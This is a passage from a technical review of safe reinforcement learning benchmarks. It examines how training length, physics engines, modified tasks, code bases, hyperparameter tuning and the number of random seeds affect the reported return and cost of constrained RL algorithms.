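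Some methods end training episodes when the agent breaks a constraint. The *OmniSafe* library (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes early-terminating versions of PPO and TRPO. If each violation has a cost of 1, an episode that stops at the first violation has a total cost of at most 1, however unsafe the policy is. For a fair comparison with other methods, test episodes must continue after a violation.

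### Where training stops

Training budgets vary even more than episode lengths.

| Experiment | Steps per training run |
|---|---|
| Agnihotri and colleagues, all tasks | 100,000 |
| Tomilin and colleagues, comparison of CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium | 2 million |
| Ray and colleagues and SafePO, most robots | 10 million |
| Spoor and colleagues, return-cost frontiers | 35 million |
| Ray and colleagues and SafePO, Doggo | 100 million |
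| Tomilin and colleagues, tests of general learning settings | 300 million |
| Tomilin and colleagues, main results | 500 million |

A short training budget favors methods that learn quickly, while methods that keep improving benefit from a longer one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag on closely matched versions of Ant Velocity in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds in each suite. The return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and finished near 3,000 in both. A comparison stopped at 1 million steps would have shown a clear lead for the CRAX version, but that lead had almost disappeared by 2 million.

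The ranking of methods can change in the same way. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-PID had a higher reward efficiency than PPO-Lag, yet PPO-Lag finished about 1% ahead, so PPO-PID must have led for part of the run. The final gap is too small to name a winner, but a table made earlier in training could have shown PPO-PID ahead.

Point Push appears to show a bigger reversal:

| Point Push runs | PPO-Lag return | PPO-PID return |
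|---|---|---|
| 300 million steps, three seeds | 25.3 | 31.4 |
| 500 million steps, three seeds | 32.1 | 20.8 |
| 500 million steps, ten seeds | 26.6 | 17.2 |

PPO-PID leads at 300 million steps and PPO-Lag leads at 500 million. But these results come from separate sets of runs, and with three seeds the 95% confidence interval on a typical CRAX task extends about 40% either side of the mean. PPO-PID's return was also a third lower in the longer runs, which looks more like chance than learning. Measuring a single set of runs at several points would give much stronger evidence.

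The stopping point also affects safety scores. In both versions of Ant Velocity, the cost kept oscillating around the limit of 25, so the same run could pass or fail depending on when it ended. Averaging over the last part of training reduces this problem.

A long run dilutes early harm in the cost rate, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent's cost is 0.25 per step for the first million steps and 0.02 afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.043 after 10 million steps, well above their target of 0.025. After 500 million steps it is 0.020, which meets the target even though the harm in the first million steps is the same.

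### Equal steps or equal hours

Giving every method the same number of steps favours methods that do more computation per step. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, which reuses past experience. In their set-up, SAC used each recorded step about 16 times on average, while PPO made six passes over each batch and then discarded it. On Reacher Reach, 500 million steps took PPO 13 minutes and SAC 41 minutes.

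With equal training steps, neither SAC-Lag, the constrained version of SAC, nor PPO-Lag was better overall. SAC-Lag scored 4,988 on Humanoid Height against 2,719 for PPO-Lag, but PPO-Lag led on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. With equal training time, SAC would have completed only about 166 million steps to PPO's 500 million, which would probably have helped PPO-Lag wherever SAC-Lag was still improving.

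Comparing algorithms over equal hours also favours whichever runs fastest on the chosen hardware and simulator. CRAX runs on a graphics processor, which suits PPO's regular cycle of collecting a large batch and then updating, but is less suited to SAC's reuse of stored experience. On a slow simulator, each new step takes longer to collect, so reusing old steps is more worthwhile. At Safety-Gymnasium's top speed of 20,000 steps per second, simulating 500 million steps takes about seven hours, so SAC's extra computation would be a smaller share of the total than on CRAX.

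Whether to measure training in steps or hours depends on what is scarce. Someone who trains entirely in a fast simulator is limited mainly by computing time, so hours are a reasonable measure. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and may cause an accident, so steps matter more. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. A method that avoids those extra accidents would gain no advantage for doing so in a benchmark that compares methods only by computing time. Researchers can plot return and cost against both steps and hours from the same training runs.

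## Is a task with the same name the same task on another simulator?

A faster simulator makes longer experiments practical, but it also changes the task slightly. In a CMDP, the transition probabilities determine what follows each action, and in a robotics benchmark the physics engine computes this. Strictly speaking, a task on a new engine is therefore a new CMDP, even if the robot, reward, cost and limit stay the same. Published scores still carry over if the change is small enough.

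### What a physics engine computes

At each time step, the engine takes the position and speed of every moving part and the forces from the robot's motors. It detects which objects are touching, computes the forces between them, and advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second. Engines differ in at least four parts of this calculation.

Every physics engine approximates collisions, because real ones are too brief and intricate to simulate exactly. MuJoCo lets objects overlap a little and finds the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem. Bullet, the engine inside PyBullet, applies repeated small impulses until objects stop moving into each other. Isaac Gym uses Nvidia's PhysX engine, which also refines its solution over several passes. Even MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, resolves contacts differently from the original, according to Tomilin and colleagues.

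MuJoCo's default time step is 2 milliseconds and PyBullet's is about 4, though task designers often change it. If the step is too long, a fast object can pass through a thin wall without the engine detecting a collision.

MuJoCo normally stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, and MJX to about 7. Rounding errors can grow quickly when a simulated robot's legs hit the ground. If an error of one part in ten million doubled every ten steps, it would be as large as the quantity itself after about 230 steps. The same sequence of actions can therefore lead to different paths on the two engines, although averages over many episodes may still agree.

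MJX does not yet support every kind of rigid-body collision that MuJoCo does, which Tomilin and colleagues list as a limitation of CRAX. Someone moving a task to MJX may have to replace an obstacle with one of a different shape.

### When touching something has a cost

These differences matter most when the cost depends directly on contact. The table groups the main costs in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX by what triggers them.

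| Trigger | Examples | Effect of the contact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Touching an object | Pillars, vases and gremlins in Safety-Gymnasium; solid hazards and forbidden feet in CRAX | Direct |
| Entering an area | Flat hazards, the boundary in Circle | Only through the robot's path |
| Moving too fast | Velocity tasks | Only through the feet's grip on the ground |
| Bending a joint too far | Robot hands in Safety-Gymnasium | Only through the ball's push on the fingers |

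Suppose a robot bumps into pillars eight times in an episode, and each step of contact has a cost of 1. On one engine the robot bounces off after two steps, for an episode cost of 16. On another the contact lasts six steps, for a cost of 48. With a limit of 25, the same driving is safe on the first engine and unsafe on the second. (These figures are invented, but nothing in the usual cost formulas rules them out.)

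Vase costs depend even more on the simulator. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues attach a cost to displacing a vase as well as to touching it, so the total can also depend on how easily the vase slides. The cost from a flat hazard depends much less on the engine, because the simulator only has to check whether the robot is inside a circle.

### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium both run on MuJoCo, which should make moving between them easy, but old and new scores probably come from different versions of the engine. Ji and colleagues replaced mujoco-py with a direct connection to MuJoCo in Safety-Gymnasium, so users can run newer releases.

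The adjustments that stopped Point and Car oscillating are more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse old scores, because those two robots appear in 12 of Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks. A robot that wobbles at the edge of a hazard may slip in and out of it, so a steadier robot could have a lower cost even if the learning method is no better. It may also be easier to steer, which would raise its return. Ji and colleagues don't report the size of either effect or compare scores from the old suite with scores from the new one.

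Their paper contains some indirect evidence. They checked SafePO, their own library, against Safety Starter Agents, the code that OpenAI published alongside Safety Gym. The comparison includes speed-limited tasks that Safety Gym never had, so they apparently ran OpenAI's code on the new suite. The table gives that code's cost on the four navigation tasks they chose, as a multiple of the limit of 25.

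| Task | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.99 | 0.77 |
| Point Button | 3.01 | 0.96 |
| Car Goal | 2.49 | 0.52 |
| Car Button | 3.65 | 0.67 |

CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks, and PPO-Lag met it on all four. Ray and colleagues found much the same in 2019, so their main conclusion about these two methods seems to hold on the new simulator, at least with their own code. The scores themselves may not be comparable. A return of 20 on the old Point Goal might correspond to 18 or 25 on the new one, so the safest course is to rerun the old method on the new simulator.

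### Ant Velocity on two engines

The Ant Velocity comparison mentioned earlier tests more directly whether a task behaves the same way after a move, in this case from MuJoCo on a CPU to MJX. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag for 2 million steps with ten seeds per suite. They chose the task because it is easy to copy, and both versions used the same four-legged body and speed limit of 2.62 metres per second.

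To put the returns on the same scale, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and fixed its episodes at 1,000 steps.

| | CRAX | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | MJX | MuJoCo |
| PPO-Lag code | CRAX's own | OmniSafe, default settings |
| Return at the start | About −10 | About −175 |
| Steps until return levelled off | About 1.0 million | About 1.9 million |
| Return at the end | Near 3,000 | Near 3,000 |
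| Cost | Oscillated around 25 | Oscillated around 25, with larger overshoots |

The matching final returns are reassuring, but the test can't isolate the engine's effect because the training code also differs. Tomilin and colleagues list network sizes, optimiser defaults and the handling of actions among the differences they left in place.

The 165-point gap at the start comes from how the learning code handles actions, not from the physics. Both programs choose motor commands partly at random, and the task subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of each command. OmniSafe sends the raw command to MuJoCo, which cuts it down to the permitted range only after the task has computed the penalty. If the motor accepts commands up to 1, a command of 2 produces the same force as a command of 1 but four times the penalty. CRAX uses the tanh function to bring every command into the permitted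 range before the task computes the penalty, so its penalty stays small.

The difference in learning speed could come from the engine, the learning code or both. The learning code could easily explain it, since changing one general PPO setting more than tripled PPO-Lag's return on another CRAX task. Tomilin and colleagues describe the test as a "sanity check" and don't claim that a training step on one version is equivalent to a step on the other.

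Even the agreement at 3,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speed limit largely fixes the return. If the task gives one point per step for each metre per second, an ant that runs at the limit for 1,000 steps earns 2,620 points for speed. A bonus for staying upright and the penalty for effort make up the rest. Almost any method that learns to run just below the limit will get a similar return, as seven of the eight constrained methods that Ji and colleagues tested on Safety-Gymnasium did. Plain PPO would be a harder test of the physics, because it ignores the speed limit. It reached about 5,900 on Safety-Gymnasium's version, and a similar result on MJX would show that the ant can run about as fast on both engines.

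The task also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is cost that depends on contact. Contact with the ground affects how the ant runs, but the ant's cost depends only on its speed. The result therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for hitting a pillar or a solid hazard.

A controlled comparison would run the same learning program with the same settings on both engines. Another good test would train a policy on one engine and measure its return and cost on the other without further training. Tomilin and colleagues did neither in their check on Ant Velocity. For now, it is reasonable to believe that CRAX's version of the task is a sound copy, but not that its scores are interchangeable with Safety-Gymnasium's.

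### Same names, harder tasks

CRAX's navigation tasks are deliberately harder than the originals. Point Goal and Point Push have more goals and denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes, all inside a walled arena. In the harder levels of Push, the goal also moves.

The Point robot is different too. Safety-Gymnasium's version has to turn to change direction, and it has a small square block on the front that helps it push boxes. Tomilin and colleagues describe CRAX's Point as a "holonomic sphere", a ball that can move in any direction without turning first, so it can sidestep a hazard that Safety-Gymnasium's Point would have to steer around.

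On Point Push, plain PPO scored 0.82 in Safety-Gymnasium and 64.5 in CRAX. Dividing PPO-Lag's return by plain PPO's removes differences in reward scale, but the ratios still differ between the two simulators. The table uses the easiest constrained level of each task and a cost limit of 25 throughout.

| Task | Safety-Gymnasium: share of PPO's return | Cost | CRAX: share of PPO's return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
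| Point Goal | 47% | 37.6 | 94% | 24.9 |
| Point Circle | 86% | 23.3 | 71% | 25.3 |
| Point Push | 98% | 33.2 | 41% | 17.6 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 72% | 19.0 | 45% | 12.0 |

In Safety-Gymnasium, safety appears to reduce reward a lot on Point Goal and very little on Point Push, while CRAX shows the opposite. The engine is only one of many possible reasons. CRAX's agents trained for 500 million steps, far longer than Safety-Gymnasium's, with different code and, on Push and Humanoid Velocity, longer episodes. A reference to "PPO-Lag on Point Push" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the suite.

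### Altered tasks that keep their old names

Researchers also modify tasks for a single paper. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced CVPO and tested it on tasks from Safety Gym and its PyBullet counterpart, with several changes to save computing time. Each step advances the simulation further, and episodes have fewer steps. The Goal task is the Button task rebuilt with a fixed layout.

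The same time in danger adds less cost when steps are longer, as the Point and Ant robots in CRAX illustrate. A robot can therefore go from exceeding a cost limit to meeting the same limit without moving any differently.

The fixed layout makes a bigger difference, because it lets an agent memorise one good route, which random layouts prevent. The CVPO paper says the layout is fixed because random layouts greatly increase training time and variance. But that variance is part of the original problem, and an agent that copes with one layout may fail on another.

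Modified tasks can then spread to other papers. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adopted the CVPO paper's modifications to speed up training, and say so in an appendix. Their main text calls the tasks the "Safety-Gym benchmark" and cites the Safety-Gymnasium paper, so a reader who follows the citation will find a different version.

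Cheng and colleagues argue that their comparisons remain valid because every method faced the same tasks. That is true within their paper, but it doesn't justify comparing their scores with Point Button or Point Push scores from other papers, or show that the same method would win on the original tasks. According to the CVPO paper, CVPO may need different settings and much longer training on the original tasks. Other methods may also need new settings when moved from the original tasks to the modified ones, so a rival that keeps its original settings could be at a disadvantage.

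Some changes alter what the agent observes without altering the physics. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained agents that learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of their actions. They used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including Point Goal and Car Goal, but modified the state representation to make the model easier to learn, as three earlier papers had done. For tasks with camera images, they gave the agent both a forward and a rear view. Their agent also repeats each chosen action for four steps, so it makes only 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode.

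A new state representation can make a good policy much easier to find, even though it doesn't change which paths are safe or how much reward they earn. This may matter a lot for SafeDreamer, because on tasks without images it calculates the cost of a planned action from the observation it predicts, and so depends heavily on what that observation contains. Huang and colleagues say that all their experiments used identical settings, which makes the comparison within the paper fairer. Their scores still shouldn't be listed in a table with results from the standard observations, especially since they replaced the usual cost limit of 25 with 2 for most methods, and with zero for SafeDreamer on tasks without images.

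Modifying a task is often sensible, and all three papers disclose their changes. But the disclosure tends to be in an appendix, while the familiar name appears in the results. Safety-Gymnasium attaches version numbers to its official tasks, as in "SafetyAntVelocity-v1". Researchers who alter a task could similarly add a suffix to its name and publish the modified code.

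## How much of a reported gain comes from code, tuning and random seeds?

Two research groups can run the same method on the same task and get different scores because they programmed the method differently, chose different settings or used different random seeds. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between two competing methods.

### One algorithm, several programs

Besides the comparison with OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents described earlier, Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with two other sources of older code for the same algorithms, Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms and the original FOCOPS program. They used three seeds and a cost limit of 25 on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four involving navigation and six with speed limits. They reported return as a share of plain PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit. The table averages their results over the ten tasks.

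| Algorithm | Code | Return (PPO = 1) | Cost (limit = 1) | Return ÷ cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4 |
| CPO | Safety Starter Agents | 0.46 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 7 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | Safety Starter Agents | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 2 |
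| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 3 |
| PPO-Lag | Safety Starter Agents | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 4 |
| FOCOPS | Original | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.39 | 4 |

Ji and colleagues summarise each program by dividing its average return by its average cost, and SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms. But the ratio does not take the cost limit into account. A nearly useless agent that earned a tenth of PPO's return at a twentieth of the permitted cost would score 2, three times the best figure in the table. Despite its higher ratio, SafePO's TRPO-Lag broke the limit on five tasks, while the other two TRPO-Lag programs broke it on three and two.

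The FOCOPS comparison is also closer than the ratio suggests. The original program far exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, which greatly raised its average cost. On the six speed-limited tasks it had a higher average return than SafePO's version (0.60 against 0.55) and a lower average cost (0.47 against 0.66).

Some differences between implementations are large. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lag reached 72% of plain PPO's return with SafePO but only 7% with Safety Starter Agents. CPO and TRPO-Lag reached only 5% each in the older Safety Starter Agents code, so the fault probably lies in something all three share rather than in how any of them handles cost.

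The choice of code can also change which method wins. If we compare only CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, and the winner on each task is the method with the highest return within the limit, SafePO and the older Safety Starter Agents produce the same outcome on just four of the ten tasks. On Point Goal, for example, TRPO-Lag wins with SafePO, but PPO-Lag wins with Safety Starter Agents. With only three seeds, chance must account for some of these differences.

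Ji and colleagues tested their own library on their own suite, so they knew SafePO far better than the other libraries and had probably adjusted it to these tasks. OpenAI's code was never designed for the speed-limited tasks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that implementations differ, but much weaker evidence that SafePO implements each algorithm most faithfully.

A larger study outside safe RL removes some of these doubts. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, using the same settings for all five and training five agents per implementation on each game. Half of the agents trained with three of the implementations beat a professional human player, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with the other two.

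Even the three better programs differed significantly on nine games. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% level should produce about three such results by chance, but some of these gaps were far too large to be chance. On Atlantis, one program averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million, because the high-scoring program let each game run longer by default. When Hundal and colleagues gave all three the same maximum episode length, the advantage on Atlantis disappeared. The same change removed the differences on two other games, but the remaining six were unexplained.

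They also repeated three experiments from an earlier study of DDPG, another learning algorithm, using a different implementation, and two of the three conclusions changed. None of this work involved a cost limit, but PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O all build on PPO and inherit its implementation choices.

Researchers sometimes compare methods implemented in different code bases. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) takes its baselines from two, Safety Starter Agents and the older rllab. Reusing existing code saves work and avoids new programming errors, but a performance gap between methods from different code bases may be due to differences in the code.

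### One PPO setting and a threefold gain

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses before training. Tomilin and colleagues started from values that others had tuned for ordinary running tasks with no cost. They then tested how much those values mattered by changing one setting at a time on three CRAX tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run.

PPO's clipping parameter, $\epsilon$, had the most striking effect. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Its objective gives no benefit for pushing that ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, so lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 makes each update more conservative. The parameter has nothing to do with safety, and FOCOPS doesn't use it.

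| Task | Clipping | PPO-Lag | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.3 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| | 0.1 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 37.4 | – |
| Point Push | 0.3 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| | 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Reacher Reach | 0.3 | 38.0 | 48.8 | 28.9 | 112.9 |
| | 0.1 | 108.7 | 94.6 | 116.4 | – |

With the original clipping range $\epsilon$, FOCOPS had the highest return on all three tasks. With the smaller range, all three PPO-based methods overtook it on Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O overtook it on Reacher Reach. The main CRAX results use the original range, so FOCOPS does well on navigation tasks partly because $\epsilon$ was poorly chosen for the PPO-based methods.

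FOCOPS improves with tuning too. It has a coefficient that controls how far each new policy may move from the last, and lowering this from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps. On this task, a paper could therefore report FOCOPS ahead of PPO-Lag by 50 to 25 if neither was tuned, behind it by 50 to 81 if only PPO-Lag was tuned, or behind it by 71 to 81 if both were.

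Three seeds are too few to trust the exact numbers, especially on Point Push. But chance is very unlikely to explain the jump there, because it appeared in all three PPO-based methods, and a clipping value of 0.2 also raised them to between 67 and 75.

Tuning also affects estimates of how much return an agent must give up to be safe. In the main results, PPO-Lag earned 41% of plain PPO's return on Point Push. With the smaller clipping range, it earned 81.2, more than plain PPO's 64.5 at the original setting. Plain PPO would presumably improve with that range too, so these runs don't show how much return is lost to safety on this task.

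Settings specific to the safety mechanisms mattered less. For PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS, changing one of them altered return by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The safety mechanism that distinguishes a method may therefore contribute less to its score than general settings that other methods share.

Cost was much steadier than return. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS finished within 2 units of the limit in all but two of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues list. This fits the way these methods keep adjusting their penalties during training. The misses were larger on Reacher Reach, where PPO-Lag reached a cost of 32.0 without the bonus for varied actions. Still, a claim that one of these methods stays close to its cost limit should hold across settings better than a claim about its return.

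### Who gets tuned?

Researchers who propose a new method usually spend months adjusting it, then run established methods for comparison. If they tuned the clipping value to 0.1 for their own PPO-based method and left PPO-Lag at 0.3, they could report three times the return on Point Push without any new idea.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. It recommends giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well, which does not mean giving them all the same settings. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses the same settings for all its baselines, which is easy to check but may suit some better than others. In CRAX, for example, one shared clipping value held back three methods but did not affect FOCOPS.

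Recent papers vary a lot in how they treat their baselines. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs PPO-Lag on its standard settings. The sensitivity test in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) varies two settings of the proposed method, using a single seed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tests a baseline more thoroughly, reporting results for a PPO-based Lagrangian method across a grid of cost limits and multiplier step sizes, with three seeds per combination.

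That grid shows how sensitive such a baseline can be. In one row, for the larger of two maps, the average return fell from 0.607 to 0.405, 0.203 and finally 0 as the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15. These averages and their standard errors are consistent with all three runs succeeding at the smallest step size, then two, then one, then none. If so, no run scored close to the 0.405 average, because two agents solved the task and the third earned nothing.

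Researchers also need a rule for choosing the best setting, and return alone is not enough when there is a cost limit. The option-shielding paper picks the setting with the fewest violations among those that solve the task. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) picks the penalty weight that gives its Lagrangian baselines the most reward while they satisfy the constraints. The first rule could make a baseline look worse in a comparison of returns, because it favors settings with fewer violations even when the agent has already met its limit.

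Searching over settings also biases the reported score upward. If someone tries ten equally good settings, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average, because it is the luckiest of the ten. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias.

### How many seeds are enough?

To find out how many seeds a fair comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of CRAX's eight easiest-level tasks. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average score using different numbers of seeds.

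| Seeds | Typical half-width of the interval, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds and an average return of 50, the interval would typically run from 30 to 70, so a 20% improvement over a rival method would be well inside it. Beyond five seeds the interval narrows slowly, and on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% of the average with all 20 seeds. On those tasks an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful, and one such failure changes the average a lot.

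Small samples can also look more reliable than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader who saw only those three runs could not have known that their agreement was a coincidence.

In the CRAX paper, for example, the tuning experiments include three-seed runs on Reacher Reach with the same settings and 500 million steps as the ten-seed runs in the main results. Costs are in brackets.

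| Method | Return, three seeds | Return, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 56.8 (24.0) | 100.2 (23.9) |
| PPO-PID | 67.9 (24.2) | 89.4 (23.4) |
| P3O | 31.4 (25.4) | 98.6 (24.6) |
| FOCOPS | 120.7 (24.1) | 149.4 (24.6) |
| PPO-Sauté | 24.8 (12.1) | 176.6 (6.2) |

PPO-Sauté goes from last place to first. P3O triples its return and moves from just above the limit to just below it. Some difference between the two sets of runs other than the seeds may have contributed, because all five methods did worse in the three-seed runs, and chance alone would move all five in the same direction only about one time in 16. Either way, someone who saw only the three-seed results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about PPO-Sauté on this task.

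### Statistics for a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate typical papers, most of which used three or five runs. The median score, the usual summary on this benchmark, varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs.

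They recommend the **interquartile mean** instead. To calculate it, researchers pool the scores from every run on every task, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Unlike an ordinary mean, it can't be dominated by one extreme score, and it varies less between samples than the median.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend showing the uncertainty of the interquartile mean with a **stratified bootstrap**. For each task, this method draws runs at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original experiment. It then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. They found that the intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

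Applying these tools to published results made many improvements doubtful. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their designers claimed to have beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, where 50% means that neither method is more likely to win.

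Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks to measure performance almost exactly. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values. They conclude that researchers shouldn't trust these intervals with fewer than about 100 seeds per task, and that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

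The two studies used different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, with scores pooled over 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required all the algorithms' intervals to be right at once, and averaged every run, including the extreme ones. Safe RL papers often have much less data to pool than either study. The P3O paper's main comparison used two tasks and five seeds, which gives ten scores per method.

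Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation than typical experiments. With 100 seeds instead of ten, the full set of CRAX experiments would take about 20 weeks, and the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly ten years.

Jordan and colleagues therefore want researchers to make softer claims about rankings and run more experiments that explain how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 reinforcement learning papers from one 2022 conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included an explanatory experiment. Safe RL has some good examples of explanatory experiments. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, tested whether a proportional term damps swings in cost, and a result like that can be useful even if nobody knows which method ranks first.

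### When the average passes and the runs fail

A cost limit makes the problem worse, because near misses like those on Point Goal add up across a suite. Suppose a method's true average cost is exactly at the limit on each of eight tasks. It would have an even chance of passing each task, however many seeds the researchers use, and a 0.4% chance of passing all eight, even though its true average cost meets the limit on every one.

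A pass can also conceal a lot of unsafe policies. Suppose ten training runs of one method, identical except for their seeds, end with these episode costs:

11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 27, 32, 38, 50

| Summary | Result | Verdict at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.0 | Pass |
| Interquartile mean (middle six runs) | 21.3 | Pass |
| 95% interval for the average | 15 to 33 | Unclear |
| Runs within the limit | 6 of 10 | Four unsafe policies |
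| Worst run | 50 | Twice the limit |

A results table would list this method as safe, with a cost of 24.0. Anyone who trained it once and put the policy on a robot would have roughly a 40% chance of getting an unsafe one. If the worst run had a cost of 62 instead of 50, the average would be 25.2 and the method would be listed as unsafe, even though the same four of the ten policies would be unsafe in both cases.

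The interquartile mean is particularly misleading here because it discards the two most dangerous policies. Discarding extreme runs is reasonable for return, since a freak high score is weak evidence of typical performance, but the worst runs are the main concern when measuring safety. Jordan and colleagues make a similar point about reward, arguing that people who want a reliable algorithm should use a measure that includes its bad results.

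Other ways of cleaning data have the same drawback. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares how widely episode costs vary during training for several methods, using five seeds on four tasks. The plots are meant partly to show each method's largest violations, but they leave out all points more than three standard deviations from the average. PPO-Lag still has larger extremes than PPO-PID in these plots, but the true extremes of both may be worse than shown.

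Reporting the share of safe runs fixes much of this, though ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If six out of ten runs are safe, the result is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. Even ten safe runs out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of runs are safe. To show that at least 90% are safe, researchers would need 29 runs without a failure.

### Ten seeds and 10,000 episodes

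Some recent papers do considerably better than averaging over three seeds. Cheng and colleagues used ten seeds, as did *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, also trained each method with ten seeds, then tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. They report interquartile means with 95% intervals and the worst violation. They also report the share of each method's 10,000 test episodes that were safe, and the interquartile mean of that share across the ten policies.

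In one task, a simulated vehicle is told to follow a winding path designed to leave its lane, but it must stay in the lane. An episode is safe only if it has no violations, which is stricter than a limit on average cost.

| Method and task | Safe episodes overall | Interquartile mean over seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag, vehicle | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% to 66.7% |
| CPO, vehicle | 64.2% | 73.7% | 32.5% to 99.6% |
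| MPS, vehicle | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% to 98.2% |
| CPO, quadrotor | 70.0% | 83.3% | 33.3% to 100% |

With 1,000 episodes per policy, luck during testing can shift a policy's share by only a few percentage points. The wide intervals for SAC-Lag and CPO must therefore come from differences between the policies. SAC-Lag's policies were safe 30.0% of the time overall, but some were almost never safe and others were much better. MPS, a rival method built around a recovery policy, performed almost identically with every seed.

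CPO's results also show that trimming can make a method look safer than it is. On both tasks, its interquartile mean is about 10 percentage points or more above its overall safety, because the calculation drops the worst seeds. Readers can see this gap only because Yun and colleagues report both figures. They also report that CPO's worst departure from the lane centre limit on the vehicle task was 77 metres.

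The 10,000 episodes still come from only ten policies per method. More test episodes make the estimate for each policy more precise, but they can't show how a policy from an eleventh training run would perform. Yun and colleagues' proposed method kept every episode safe on both tasks, but the stronger evidence about its future runs is a mathematical proof, which holds if the equations describing the robot's motion are accurate.

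## Do algorithm rankings carry over from one suite to another?

The reversal in CPO's results between 2017 and 2019 is a clear warning against assuming that rankings carry over.

### CPO in 2017 and 2019

The CPO paper tested the algorithm on Circle with a point robot, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid, and on Gather with the point and the ant. It compared CPO with a method close to what later papers call TRPO-Lag, which used the same kind of trust-region update but adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. CPO moved the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there. The multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected, though it usually met the limit by the end of training.

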